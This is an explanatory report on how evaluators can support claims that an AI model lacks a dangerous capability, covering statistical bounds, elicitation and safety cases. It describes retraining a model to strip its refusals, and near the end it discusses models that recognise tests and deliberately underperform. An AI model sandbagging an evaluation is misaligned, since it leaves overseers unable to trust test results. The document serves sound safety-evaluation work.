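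The developer can check which explanation is true in the transcripts, which record what M was doing when each run ended. If the crashed runs had got further than the others, the developer should fix the debugger and repeat all 300 runs. Repeating only the 60 crashed runs would not be enough, because only about 15 of the new runs would reach the debugger and the 240 old runs would still include too few that did. If the developer saved the state of each run, it could instead resume the 60 from just before the crash.

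### Explaining away unwelcome results

This reading requires judgement, which evaluators may use to get the result they want. A developer eager to release M could call every success cheating and every failure genuine, and a rival could do the reverse. An automatic score may be wrong, but nobody can argue with it case by case.

The usual answer is to set the rules before seeing the results. The International Network recommends preregistration, in which evaluators write down and approve their experiments, and even draft the report, before they start setting up the model for testing. For M, the rules would define what counts as a crash or a cheat, and require evaluators to check successes as carefully as failures. They would also require the developer to publish the result with and without the excluded runs, so that readers could see how much the exclusions change it.

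Using several readers who can't see each other's verdicts also helps. Dong and colleagues gave written instructions to two AI models from different companies and two groups of people. All four judged the same 104 runs, a set that deliberately included every run on which the AI models had disagreed. The human groups agreed with each other on 85.6% of these runs, but the share of verdicts considered wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%, depending on the reader. Given that range, a developer could still get a convenient answer by choosing its reader afterwards, so the rules should also name the readers.

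Readers agree more when the question is simple. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when readers agree no more than chance and 1 when they always agree. In *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), an audit of a data-engineering benchmark, kappa was 0.851 on whether the agent or the benchmark caused an error and 0.755 on which of 14 types the error was. Dong and colleagues' AI readers reached 0.71 on whether a verdict was right, but only 0.41 on why the agent had failed. An inability argument depends mainly on the simpler judgement of whether M or the test caused a score of zero.

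### Grading the evidence on loss of control

Fixed rules and several readers can also help in judging whole studies. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies bearing on the risk that developers will no longer be able to predict or steer an AI system. The studies covered eight properties, such as strategic deception and the ability of a system to copy itself. Some covered more than one, which made 25 pairs of study and property. Three raters graded each pair on construct validity, on external validity and on content validity, which is whether the test covers all important parts of the property. The majority grades were:

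| | Reasonable | Proceed with caution | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | 7 | 15 | 3 |
| Content validity | 1 | 24 | 0 |
| External validity | 0 | 24 | 1 |

The rubric had no separate heading for internal validity. Raters could mark a study down for obvious measurement flaws or memorised test items, but they had no instruction to check for broken tasks or incorrect scoring. A study with a faulty scoring program could therefore have earned a good grade.

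Contamination mattered for one study, which reported that models can often detect when they are being tested. All three raters called its construct validity insufficient. The models may have seen the public test questions in training, so they could have been recalling those questions instead of detecting a test.

The raters were unanimous on 45 of the 75 grades, but kappa was only 0.24, which is misleadingly low because 78.7% of individual ratings were "caution", so a lot of agreement was likely by chance. A measure designed for such lopsided ratings gave 0.67. However, the raters were not wholly independent, since they could see the same AI-written critiques of the studies.

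Only one pair was rated "reasonable" on two of the three headings, and it was a negative result in which models failed tests of situational awareness, the ability to know and use facts about themselves and their circumstances. From all six studies of that property, Uuk and colleagues judged it "weakly implausible" in the models tested, which date from mid-2025 or earlier. They then checked how the verdict would change with different raters. Stricter grading changed it to "highly implausible", presumably because it disqualified the studies that had found some awareness but not the negative one. More generous grading changed it to "weakly plausible". Situational awareness was the only one of the eight properties for which the choice of rater could reverse the conclusion.

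## How many failed attempts show that an ability is absent

Suppose M's developer repairs the debugger, repeats all 300 runs and reads every transcript. This time the tools work and the scoring program accepts the known solutions, but M still fails every run, so its scores of zero are accurate. M might still have some small chance of success and have been unlucky 300 times, so the developer needs to know how large that chance could be.

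### The bound for zero successes

Let p be the probability that M succeeds in one run. Assume for now that p is the same in every run and that the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the next. M then fails a single run with probability 1 − p and n runs in a row with probability (1 − p)^n.

If p were 5%, the chance of 300 straight failures would be about one in five million, so the failures rule that rate out. If p were 0.1%, the chance would be 74%, so the failures are very weak evidence against it. To set a cutoff between these rates, the developer chooses a small probability a and excludes every p for which (1 − p)^n is at most a. The lowest excluded rate is 1 − a^(1/n). With a = 0.05 and n = 300, that is 0.99%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that M's success rate is below about 1%.

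For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the 95% bound is roughly 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought this rule to doctors' attention in a 1983 article titled "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" For 99% confidence, the bound is roughly 4.6/n, which raises M's bound to 1.5%.

The 95% means that if M's true rate were 1% or more, the method would wrongly exclude that rate at most 5% of the time. The probability that M's rate is below 1% is a different quantity, because it also depends on how capable M seemed before the test.

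A success rate just under 1% would still produce about 100 successes in 10,000 real attempts. Lowering the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many runs. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists 29 clean trials for a bound of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. A bound of 0.01% takes about 30,000.

### An attacker can try more than once

Whether 1% is low enough depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If a run costs $2, the data analyst with $1,000 can afford 500 runs, and she may need only one success. At a success rate of 0.99% per run, her chance of at least one success in 500 independent runs is over 99%. So the developer's 300 failed runs don't rule out an attacker who is almost sure to succeed.

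To keep her chance below 5%, M's success rate per run would have to be about 1 in 10,000, and showing that takes about 29,000 runs without a success, costing about $58,000. The developer could instead give each test run the full $1,000, so that one run represents her whole campaign. Then 300 failures without a success would put the chance that the campaign succeeds below 1%. Those runs would cost up to $300,000, but they would also show what M can do when it has time to build on its earlier work, which thousands of short runs would not.

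The 99% figure is correct only if her attempts are independent, and attempts on a single target probably aren't. M may be unable to find the flaw in one company's software however often she asks, yet find the flaw in another's in half of its tries. The same problem affects the developer's own test.

### Ten runs on each of thirty tasks

Suppose the 300 runs were ten attempts at each of 30 challenges. If M fails a challenge nine times, a tenth failure adds little information. Statisticians measure this redundancy with the within-task correlation (or intraclass correlation), ρ, which is 0 if runs on the same task are no more alike than runs on different tasks, and 1 if every run on a task has the same result.

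With m runs per task, the usual correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For ten runs per task and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 300 runs are then worth about 55 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to about 5%. Other designs and correlations give:

| Design | Assumed correlation | Effective sample | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tasks, 1 run each | any | 300 | 1.0% |
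| 100 tasks, 3 runs each | 0.5 | 150 | 2.0% |
| 30 tasks, 10 runs each | 0.2 | 107 | 2.8% |
| 30 tasks, 10 runs each | 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 30 tasks, 10 runs each | 0.8 | 37 | 7.9% |
| 30 tasks, 10 runs each | 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns that using an effective sample size in the zero-success formula gives only a rough approximation. The bound also depends on how M's ability varies from task to task. Suppose M can solve a few challenges about half the time and can never solve the rest. Ten failures on a challenge then make it almost certain that M can't solve it. If M fails all ten attempts on each of thirty challenges, the upper bound is 9.5% for the share it can solve and about 5% for its overall success rate. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each task's success rate can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. With the same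 correlation of 0.5, that model gives a bound of about 3.4%. Both bounds on the overall success rate are several times higher than the 1% a developer would get by ignoring the correlation.

A correlation of 0.5 is a plausible guess. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran AI agents up to 64 times per question on two harmless benchmarks. On GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use, the correlation ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest. On FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts from several documents, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.71.

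M's developer can't measure the correlation from its own results. The correlation is the variance between tasks divided by the total variance, and both are zero when every run fails, so the formula gives 0/0. Some software may report a correlation of zero in such cases, but that isn't evidence that the runs are independent. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) reports an estimate of exactly zero from a small set of results and explains that it was an artefact of the method, which had rounded an impossible negative variance up to zero.

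The developer could estimate the correlation from easier challenges that M sometimes solves, or from a stronger model's results on the same challenges. The spread in the GAIA results suggests that such an estimate could be quite wrong. It is safer to assume a correlation of 1 and count tasks rather than attempts, which gives M a bound of 9.5%.

More attempts at the same challenges would help little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that the effective sample from one item can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between runs on that item. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand runs on one challenge give less information than two independent runs. Mustahsan and colleagues therefore recommend spreading a fixed number of runs over as many tasks as possible. In their example, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error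 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each.

Repeated runs still help show whether M can solve a particular challenge. Khurdi tested whether AI agents working in business software would make unauthorised, irreversible changes. No agent made them on every run of any task. Among the 13 model-task pairs in the development set that produced damage at least once, a single run would have missed it 80% of the time on average. If M solves a challenge one time in five, ten runs would all fail only 11% of the time.

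Developers sometimes don't report which unit they counted. Kaur cites the Claude 2 model card, in which Anthropic reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts after sampling five responses per prompt. Four in 328 is a rate per prompt, but users receive individual responses, and readers can't calculate the rate per response from the published figures.

### Exact tests and sequential tests

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the claim that a model lacks a capability as a hypothesis test. The developer sets a threshold success rate in advance and presumes that the model's true rate is at least that high. Only a sufficiently low number of successes overturns this presumption. The zero-success bound is the simplest case, and their exact tests also cover results with a few successes.

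A test that allows no successes can fail a harmless model, so it helps to allow a few. Suppose the threshold is 1% and the developer plans 299 independent runs with no successes allowed. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% would fail this test 26% of the time. If the developer instead plans 628 runs, about twice as many, and allows up to two successes, the same model passes 97% of the time, while a model at the 1% threshold still has only a 5% chance of passing.

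A developer who checks the results as they come in and stops when they look good, perhaps to save money, loses the guarantee. In an extreme version, the developer restarts the count after each success and stops at 299 failures in a row. A model with a 1% success rate would eventually pass that test, after about 1,900 runs on average. Ordinary significance tests have the same weakness. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that anyone who keeps checking such a test as data arrive will eventually get a "significant" result, even if there is no effect.

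A sequential test allows for this checking. The best-known version, which Abraham Wald published in 1945, keeps a running score of how much better one hypothesis explains the results than another. If the harmless success rate is 0.1% and the dangerous rate is 1%, each failure is slightly more likely under the harmless rate, so it multiplies the score by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. Each success is ten times as likely under the dangerous rate, so it divides the score by ten. The developer clears the model if the score ever reaches 20, and a model with the dangerous rate has at most a 5% chance of reaching it, no matter when the developer checks. M would reach 20 after 332 straight failures. If it succeeded once along the way, it would need roughly 250 more failures.

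Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that when the capability is absent, a sequential test needs up to 40% fewer runs on average than a fixed plan like the one with 628 runs, with the same guarantees. But no test can rule out a 1% success rate for M at 95% confidence in fewer than 299 independent runs, because a model with that rate would fail 298 times in a row slightly more than 5% of the time.

### Several abilities at once

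Developers usually test for many dangerous abilities, and each test brings another chance of error. If a model had ten dangerous abilities, each just at its threshold, ten independent tests with a 5% error rate would wrongly clear it of at least one ability 40% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With ten abilities, each test must meet a 0.5% error rate. For a threshold of 1%, that takes 528 runs without a success instead of 299. The Simes correction is less strict.

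By contrast, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, warn that strict corrections such as Bonferroni can hide real risks. They have in mind trials that presume the model gives people no help, so a stricter test makes danger harder to detect. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi instead presume that the ability is present, and under that presumption a stricter test makes it harder to declare a model safe.

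A developer that will release M only if it passes all ten tests doesn't need the correction. If M has any of the abilities, it will be released only if the test for that ability fails to detect it, and the chance of that is at most 5% however many other tests there are. The correction matters when the developer acts on each result separately, for example by dropping the safeguards for each ability that M appears to lack.

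Published claims often fall short of even the basic standard. When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data, they found that several widely cited negative findings came from too few runs to support the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims implied. Outsiders often can't do the calculation. Kaur looked at nine public documents from AI developers and found just one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials.

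### How far a clean result should shift belief

A bound doesn't measure how much more confident anyone should be that M is harmless, but one can work this out by comparing how likely the result was under two specific hypotheses. The ratio of those probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is the factor by which the result changes the odds between the hypotheses.

Kaur works this out for tests that count a model's harmful answers to adversarial prompts. Suppose a dangerous model answers 0.1% of prompts harmfully and a safe one 0.05%. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the number in the popular benchmark AdvBench, the likelihood ratio is 0.77. Someone who began with even odds that the model was dangerous would still put the probability at about 44%. This is weak evidence because both rates are so low that either model would probably give no harmful answers (59% and 77%, respectively).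 If the rates were 1% and 0.5%, the same result would have a likelihood ratio of 0.07, cutting the odds of danger by a factor of about 14.

The choice matters just as much for M. With 300 independent failures, the results are:

| Dangerous rate | Harmless rate | Odds of danger fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 20 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 1.2 |
| 0.01% | 0 | 1.03 |

A developer could quote the first row and a critic the last, and both would be right about the arithmetic. They would disagree about how high a success rate has to be before it is dangerous, which can't be determined from the 300 runs.

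The evidence needed also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a harmless one, and the odds before testing are even. Kaur shows that the developer should then release only if the tests cut the odds of danger by a factor of 100. Distinguishing a 1% success rate from a 0.5% rate to that standard takes 915 trials with no successes, and distinguishing 0.01% from 0.005% takes about 92,000.

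Kaur concludes that for very rare harms, no benchmark of feasible size can provide the evidence, and developers should look for it elsewhere. One alternative is a more thorough test. If an expert campaign could elicit the harm from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign would divide the odds that a model is dangerous by nine. About 4,400 failed prompts would be needed for the same reduction if dangerous models produced the harm on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, a failure would cut the odds by only a third.

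These percentages are illustrative, and a developer would have to measure its own. It could measure the first by running the campaign on a model known to have the ability. Kaur finds that laboratories often have such models but almost never report the result. The developer also has to count campaigns rather than prompts, because an expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last answer, has run only one trial.

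Zhou and colleagues reach a related result for auditors who choose each test in light of earlier ones. Passing such an audit rules out a serious weak spot only if the auditor's strategy would eventually have found one. For an inability claim, the weak spot would be a kind of task at which M succeeds, so a poor red team's failure to find one shows very little, even after months of searching.

### "No significant difference" and equivalence tests

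Researchers often make the same mistake of reading too much into a negative result when they compare two groups of people. Suppose 14 of 100 data analysts find a flaw with M's help, and 10 of 100 do with web search alone. The difference is not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +13 percentage points, so M might be useless or might more than double the number of analysts who succeed. The developer might announce that M makes no difference, but the result would not support that claim.

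Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call treating a non-significant result as proof of no difference one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science. Such a result can mean that there is no meaningful difference, or that the study was too small or too noisy to detect one. A small enough study would find "no significant difference" for almost any model, so accepting that finding as evidence of inability would give developers an incentive to test badly.

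Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the claim of no effect. No test can show that a difference is exactly zero, so researchers decide the smallest difference that would matter, then test whether the data rule out a difference at least that large. The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests, one against an upper limit and one against a lower limit. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting these limits beforehand.

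Suppose M's developer decides that a gain of 10 percentage points would be dangerous. In the trial with 100 analysts per group, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the gain is about 11.5 points, so the developer can't rule out a 10-point gain. If a trial with 600 per group found the same success rates, 14% and 10%, the upper limit would be about 7 points and M would pass. The difference would also be statistically significant, which would mean that M gives people some help, but less than the amount the developer had decided was dangerous. Only the upper limit matters for an inability claim, because nobody worries that M might make attackers less successful.

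Whether a trial is large enough depends heavily on the chosen limit. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the effect of concern, and give a fivefold improvement in performance as an example of such an effect. The small trial of M rules out a fivefold rise in the success rate, but not a doubling.

### What the sampled tasks leave out

All these calculations treat the test runs as a sample from some larger set of possible runs, and the results hold only for that set. Barnett and Thiergart accept that benchmarks support statistical predictions about tasks drawn from the same set, but they point out that real tasks don't come from a standardised set. Kaur gives the extreme case, in which a model does harm only in situations that almost never occur in the test but make up almost all of real use. A test that finds no harm then places no limit on how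 often the model does harm in practice, however many runs it includes.

M's 30 challenges may not be a random sample of anything, since somebody wrote them or picked them from a website. If none of them involves a neglected system with its factory password, the zeros are no evidence of how M would do on one. The bound also applies only to the prompt and token budget M had in the test. Assuming a correlation of 0.5, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that M, set up as it was in the test, would succeed in fewer than about 5% of runs on challenges like these 30.

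## Whether the test drew out all that the model can do

A data analyst using M could change the prompt and tools that the developer chose for the test, and spend more than $2 on a run. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one test configuration unless it describes how the testers got the model to perform. It cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, in which the elicitation method affected performance on some agent tasks much more than the model version did.

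### Prompts and agent software

The easiest step is to rewrite the prompt. M may give up early because nobody told it how long it could work, so a tester reads the failed runs, changes the instructions and tries again. A model can also revise its own prompts. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) had an open model do this after failed attempts at capture-the-flag challenges. They also let it redesign its workflow (the order in which the agent plans, uses tools and checks its work), train on its own successful runs, make more attempts and take more steps in each. The model had no help from a stronger model or from outside solutions. With eight hours of computing on one high-end chip, an attacker could raise the agent's success rate on 36 high-school challenges by more than 40% relative to the baseline, which would turn a score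 of 50% into more than 70%.

The model was fairly small and the challenges were easy, so the gain may differ for a frontier model on harder tasks. But company tests at the time did not use most of these options. According to Wei and colleagues, OpenAI's tests of o3 allowed 12 attempts per challenge and Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet allowed 30, but neither company let the agent improve its prompts or workflow, or train on its successes.

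Better agent software can raise scores a lot, though sometimes only by saving time. On Terminal-Bench, OpenAI's models score much higher with the agent program Codex than with Terminus-2, but *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that most of this gap closes when the time limit rises to as much as 32 times the original. A tester with mediocre software can therefore partly compensate by giving the model more time.

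### Attempts and computing budget

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave frontier models token budgets from ten to a thousand times the usual size. When a run grew too long for a model to take in at once, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary so that the model could carry on. On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, the gains from the top of the usual range to the new limit were:

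| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
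| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large averages hide big differences between models. The small gains in software engineering partly reflect how generous the usual budgets already were.

Models could also submit up to 999 answers in a run. When a run counted as a success if any answer was right, average performance rose by 6 to 17 points from the first submission to the best level reached. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the software gave the model feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when it didn't.

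That kind of feedback is realistic for hacking because, as Wei and colleagues point out, an attacker can usually see whether an exploit has worked. But she can't always retry as freely as she could against a program on her own computer. A login page may lock her out after a few failures, so she would have to practise elsewhere and then get it right in one attempt.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the results of cybersecurity tests are especially sensitive to the token budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the testing company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget per attempt rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published later that year, measures how the budget affects the length of task that a model can complete 80%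 of the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would take. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from roughly two hours to 14 hours.

A low token limit cuts off the hardest tasks first, because models need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. One of AISI's exercises, a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so if testers had stopped every run at 10 million, even the models able to complete it would have failed.

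M's limit may have been too low for the same reason. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average with a 50-million-token limit, so at similar prices M's $2 paid for at most about 10 million tokens. Repeating all 300 runs with the higher limit would cost about $3,000, which a frontier developer can easily afford.

Evaluators usually judge whether a budget is large enough by plotting success against tokens. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the score is only a lower bound. M's curve is flat at zero, which could mean either that it has levelled off or that M is a little short of its first success, so the developer needs a measure of partial progress. In The Last Ones, for example, models earn credit for each of 32 steps. On M's challenges, the developer could record whether M found the suspicious code and whether it understood the flaw, then raise the budget until those results stop improving.

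Even then, the test set-up may have caused the plateau. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets helped agents on some attack tasks but brought no meaningful gain on a set of defensive investigations. In those investigations, agents often spent the extra money on more searches after missing the key piece of evidence. A better prompt or tool might have improved their results.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

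Anyone can download an open-weight model and, with enough skill, retrain it, and nobody can recall it after release. OpenAI accepts in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that a rigorous risk assessment has to cover the changes a malicious user could feasibly make. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before its release, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They simulated an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing, who could retrain the model but not build a similar one from scratch.

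Researchers first used reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards desired outputs, to make the model answer unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero with little loss of general ability. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored 0% because it refused to answer, while human experts scored about 20%. After further training, the model did better than the experts, so it would have been wrong to read its original score as inability.

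The researchers also trained the model on biology tasks with a web browser. The model improved on many tests, mostly because it had stopped refusing and could browse, but it still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

Training on 264 capture-the-flag challenges achieved much less. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and it solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. The model had never refused the cyber tasks, so training had no refusals to remove, and browsing seldom helped. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits and abandoning promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought a well-resourced attacker might manage that many attempts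 when searching open-source code for flaws, but probably not when trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI concluded that even the retrained model stayed below "High", the company's capability threshold for both biology and cybersecurity, and released gpt-oss. Much of the evidence was a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had already judged below High. The retrained model scored lower than o3 on nearly all of OpenAI's own tests. The conclusion therefore depends on whether OpenAI was right about o3, and OpenAI's reasons for that judgement had drawn criticism two months earlier.

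### Why fine-tuning can fail

When fine-tuning doesn't help, the model may lack the ability, or the training may have been poor. Goemans and colleagues point out that a model may be unable to learn from the solutions it sees but still be able to solve the task in a way the testers never thought of. In OpenAI's study, researchers trained gpt-oss on a stronger model's successful runs, then tried again with the runs reworded by gpt-oss, and neither attempt improved its cyber scores. Perhaps gpt-oss couldn't do the tasks, or it needed different examples.

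Some attackers may also have better training data than the testers. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a state with a private database of software vulnerabilities. OpenAI's training set had no real examples of previously unknown flaws. The company had also filtered hazardous biology out of the model's original training data, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that putting it back might produce further gains. Even with good data, a model may learn the training tasks without getting better at others.

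As with an expert campaign, M's developer could check its training method on a model known to have the ability, ideally one that rarely shows it without help. If the method doesn't draw out the ability in that model, its failure with M is weak evidence that M lacks the ability.

A success can be ambiguous too, because training may have added the ability being tested. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes a model more reliable at tasks already within its reach from training that extends its reach. If M found flaws only after being trained on a thousand expert solutions, the skill might be new. For an inability argument, whether the skill is new matters less than whether an attacker could do the same training. A data analyst with $1,000 could not assemble OpenAI's datasets, but a state that stole M's weights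 might have better ones.

### How hard testers should try

Goemans and colleagues match the elicitation effort to the attacker in the risk model. Limited elicitation may be enough for an unsophisticated attacker, but for a sophisticated one testers need the best available methods. In that case, they should keep improving the prompts, tools, agent software and training until they see no more failures with trivial causes and further work brings little gain. They should also document what they did and let independent reviewers read the transcripts.

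METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists an intention to avoid underestimating what a model can do as a recurring feature of company policies. The EU Code goes further. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of its Appendix 3.2, elicitation must match the attackers' skills, be at least state of the art, and suit the way people will normally use the model. If M's developer plans to sell it with a code-running tool and a large token budget, the tests must include both, even if the attacker could not have built the tool herself. According to the institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Code also calls for outside evaluators to have access to the versions with the fewest safety mitigations.

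Matching one attacker is not enough, however, because M will face every attacker. Suppose ten testers work for four weeks, or about 1,600 hours in total. If M has 100 million users and one in 100,000 spends ten hours trying to misuse it, those 1,000 people spend 10,000 hours in total. They can keep trying for as long as M is available, and anyone who finds a good method can share it with everyone else.

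Testers can't spend as many hours on M as its users will, so they need advantages that users lack. They can use a version that never refuses, fine-tune it, give it hints or spend far more on each attempt. If M still fails, it is much more likely to fail for people without that help. Telling M when it has found the right flag, however, gives testers no real advantage over a hacker, because she can already see when her exploit has worked. Any advantage also shrinks after release as users' tools improve.

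### Can testers try too hard?

A team of specialists will get more out of M than a novice would, so their results may exaggerate the danger. Wallace and colleagues note that building some of their biology datasets required more expertise than a novice would probably have. They present their results as helping to estimate an upper bound on what a novice could gain. McFadyen and colleagues also say that performance at low budgets is informative about misuse by people with few resources.

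This objection matters little when the model fails. If experts can't get M to find a flaw, a data analyst is very unlikely to. But if M succeeds only after a million dollars' worth of training, the result doesn't show that the analyst could get the same success with $1,000, and the developer might hold back a useful model unnecessarily.

She may not have to repeat the work herself, since others can publish what they have built. People have already released "uncensored" versions of many open models. A sensible approach is for the developer to test M with full effort first and, if M succeeds, repeat the tests with only the money, skills and public tools that the analyst could obtain. Trials with real people are still necessary to measure how much help novices get in practice.

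### Criticism of company reports

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind underestimate what their models can do and publish too little for outsiders to tell by how much. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for one version of Claude Sonnet and 0.24 for its successor. METR had already obtained 0.51 with the older version. Anthropic said in its report that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but Stein-Perlman thinks the company should have explained the difference. Google DeepMind's score on its only AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

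Stein-Perlman admits to picking striking examples, because too little information is public for a systematic comparison. The examples show that large errors happen, but not how common they are.

He also complains that the companies don't explain why their results indicate safety. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. On three of its four biology tests, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts, and on the fourth it did so well that OpenAI said the test was nearing its ceiling. OpenAI still judged the model to be below the threshold, without saying what result would have changed its mind. Google DeepMind published scores on six multiple-choice tests of chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge with no human scores for comparison. This lack of explanation seems a more serious problem than poor elicitation, because better elicitation would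 only produce a more accurate score, and readers still wouldn't know what score would count as dangerous.

In the discussion of *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* on the forum LessWrong, nobody identified themselves as replying for a company. One commenter defended very high thresholds, arguing that current tests don't require the long-term memory that real work does. Another reported using Claude Sonnet 4 to find previously unknown software flaws and said that any tester who couldn't do the same lacked skill. That is only an anecdote, but testers need to anticipate this kind of user success.

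The Future of Life Institute compared reports on models up to late 2025. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all described some of their elicitation, such as tools, agent software or repeated attempts, though OpenAI's report on GPT-5 did not always specify which tests used which method. It found no mention of elicitation for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Even when a report lists its methods, the list can't show that the effort was sufficient. Readers would learn more from scores at several budgets, which AISI says leading developers have begun to report.

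### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested might perform worse on purpose. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be able to do this. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected.

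Even a modest chance of deliberate failure limits how much evidence failed runs can provide, however many there are. Suppose there is a 20% chance that M, if it had the ability, would recognise the challenges and hold back in every run. The chance of an able M scoring zero in every run would then be at least 20%. Zeros in every run could therefore raise the odds that M lacks the ability by a factor of five at most, whether there were three hundred runs or three million.

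Fine-tuning offers some protection against deliberate failure, because it trains the model directly to succeed. Goemans and colleagues argue that a model could resist this training only after a sudden jump in ability, and that steady progress from one model to the next is some evidence against such a jump. But fine-tuning can also fail for ordinary reasons, such as unsuitable training examples, so a poor result afterwards doesn't rule out deliberate failure.

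Goemans and colleagues consider the problem less relevant when a safety case deals only with misuse. That is reasonable if M would also hold back from the attacker, since she would get no help from it. But if M holds back only when it recognises a test, she could use an ability that the testers never saw.

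## From test tasks to harmful tasks

Suppose M's developer has now given M better tools, further training and a 50-million-token budget, and M still finds no flags. The developer can fairly say that M cannot solve these 30 challenges. But the inability claim is about whether a data analyst could use M to attack a water company. Nobody can test that directly without attacking one, so the developer has to infer it from tasks that are safe to run.

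### The cyber template

Goemans and colleagues set out this reasoning for cyberattacks as a chain of claims. The claim at the top is too broad to test, so the developer either splits it into parts or swaps it for a claim about something similar that is easier to measure. Every such move relies on an assumption, which Goemans and colleagues write down as a "side-claim" so that a reviewer can challenge it. For M, the chain runs as follows:

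1. Objective: releasing M creates no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer splits this into familiar kinds of attack and novel ones. It can't list attacks that nobody has thought of, so for those it commits to monitoring how people use M and taking it offline if something new appears. The rest of the chain deals with familiar attacks.
2. Risk model: M cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as a water company. The side-claim is that the developer has chosen the right risk models.
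3. Proxy tasks: M scores below a set mark on two collections of capture-the-flag challenges, one on finding flaws and one on exploiting them. The side-claim is that the tasks and the mark are adequate.
4. Evaluation set-up: M stays below the mark whether it works alone, works with a tester who can give hints, or helps a person in a trial. The side-claim is that these set-ups cover the ways an attacker would use it.
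5. Result: the scores themselves. The side-claim is that the testers drew out as much ability as the attacker could.

M's 300 runs cover only part of this, since M worked alone and the challenges tested only whether it could find flaws.

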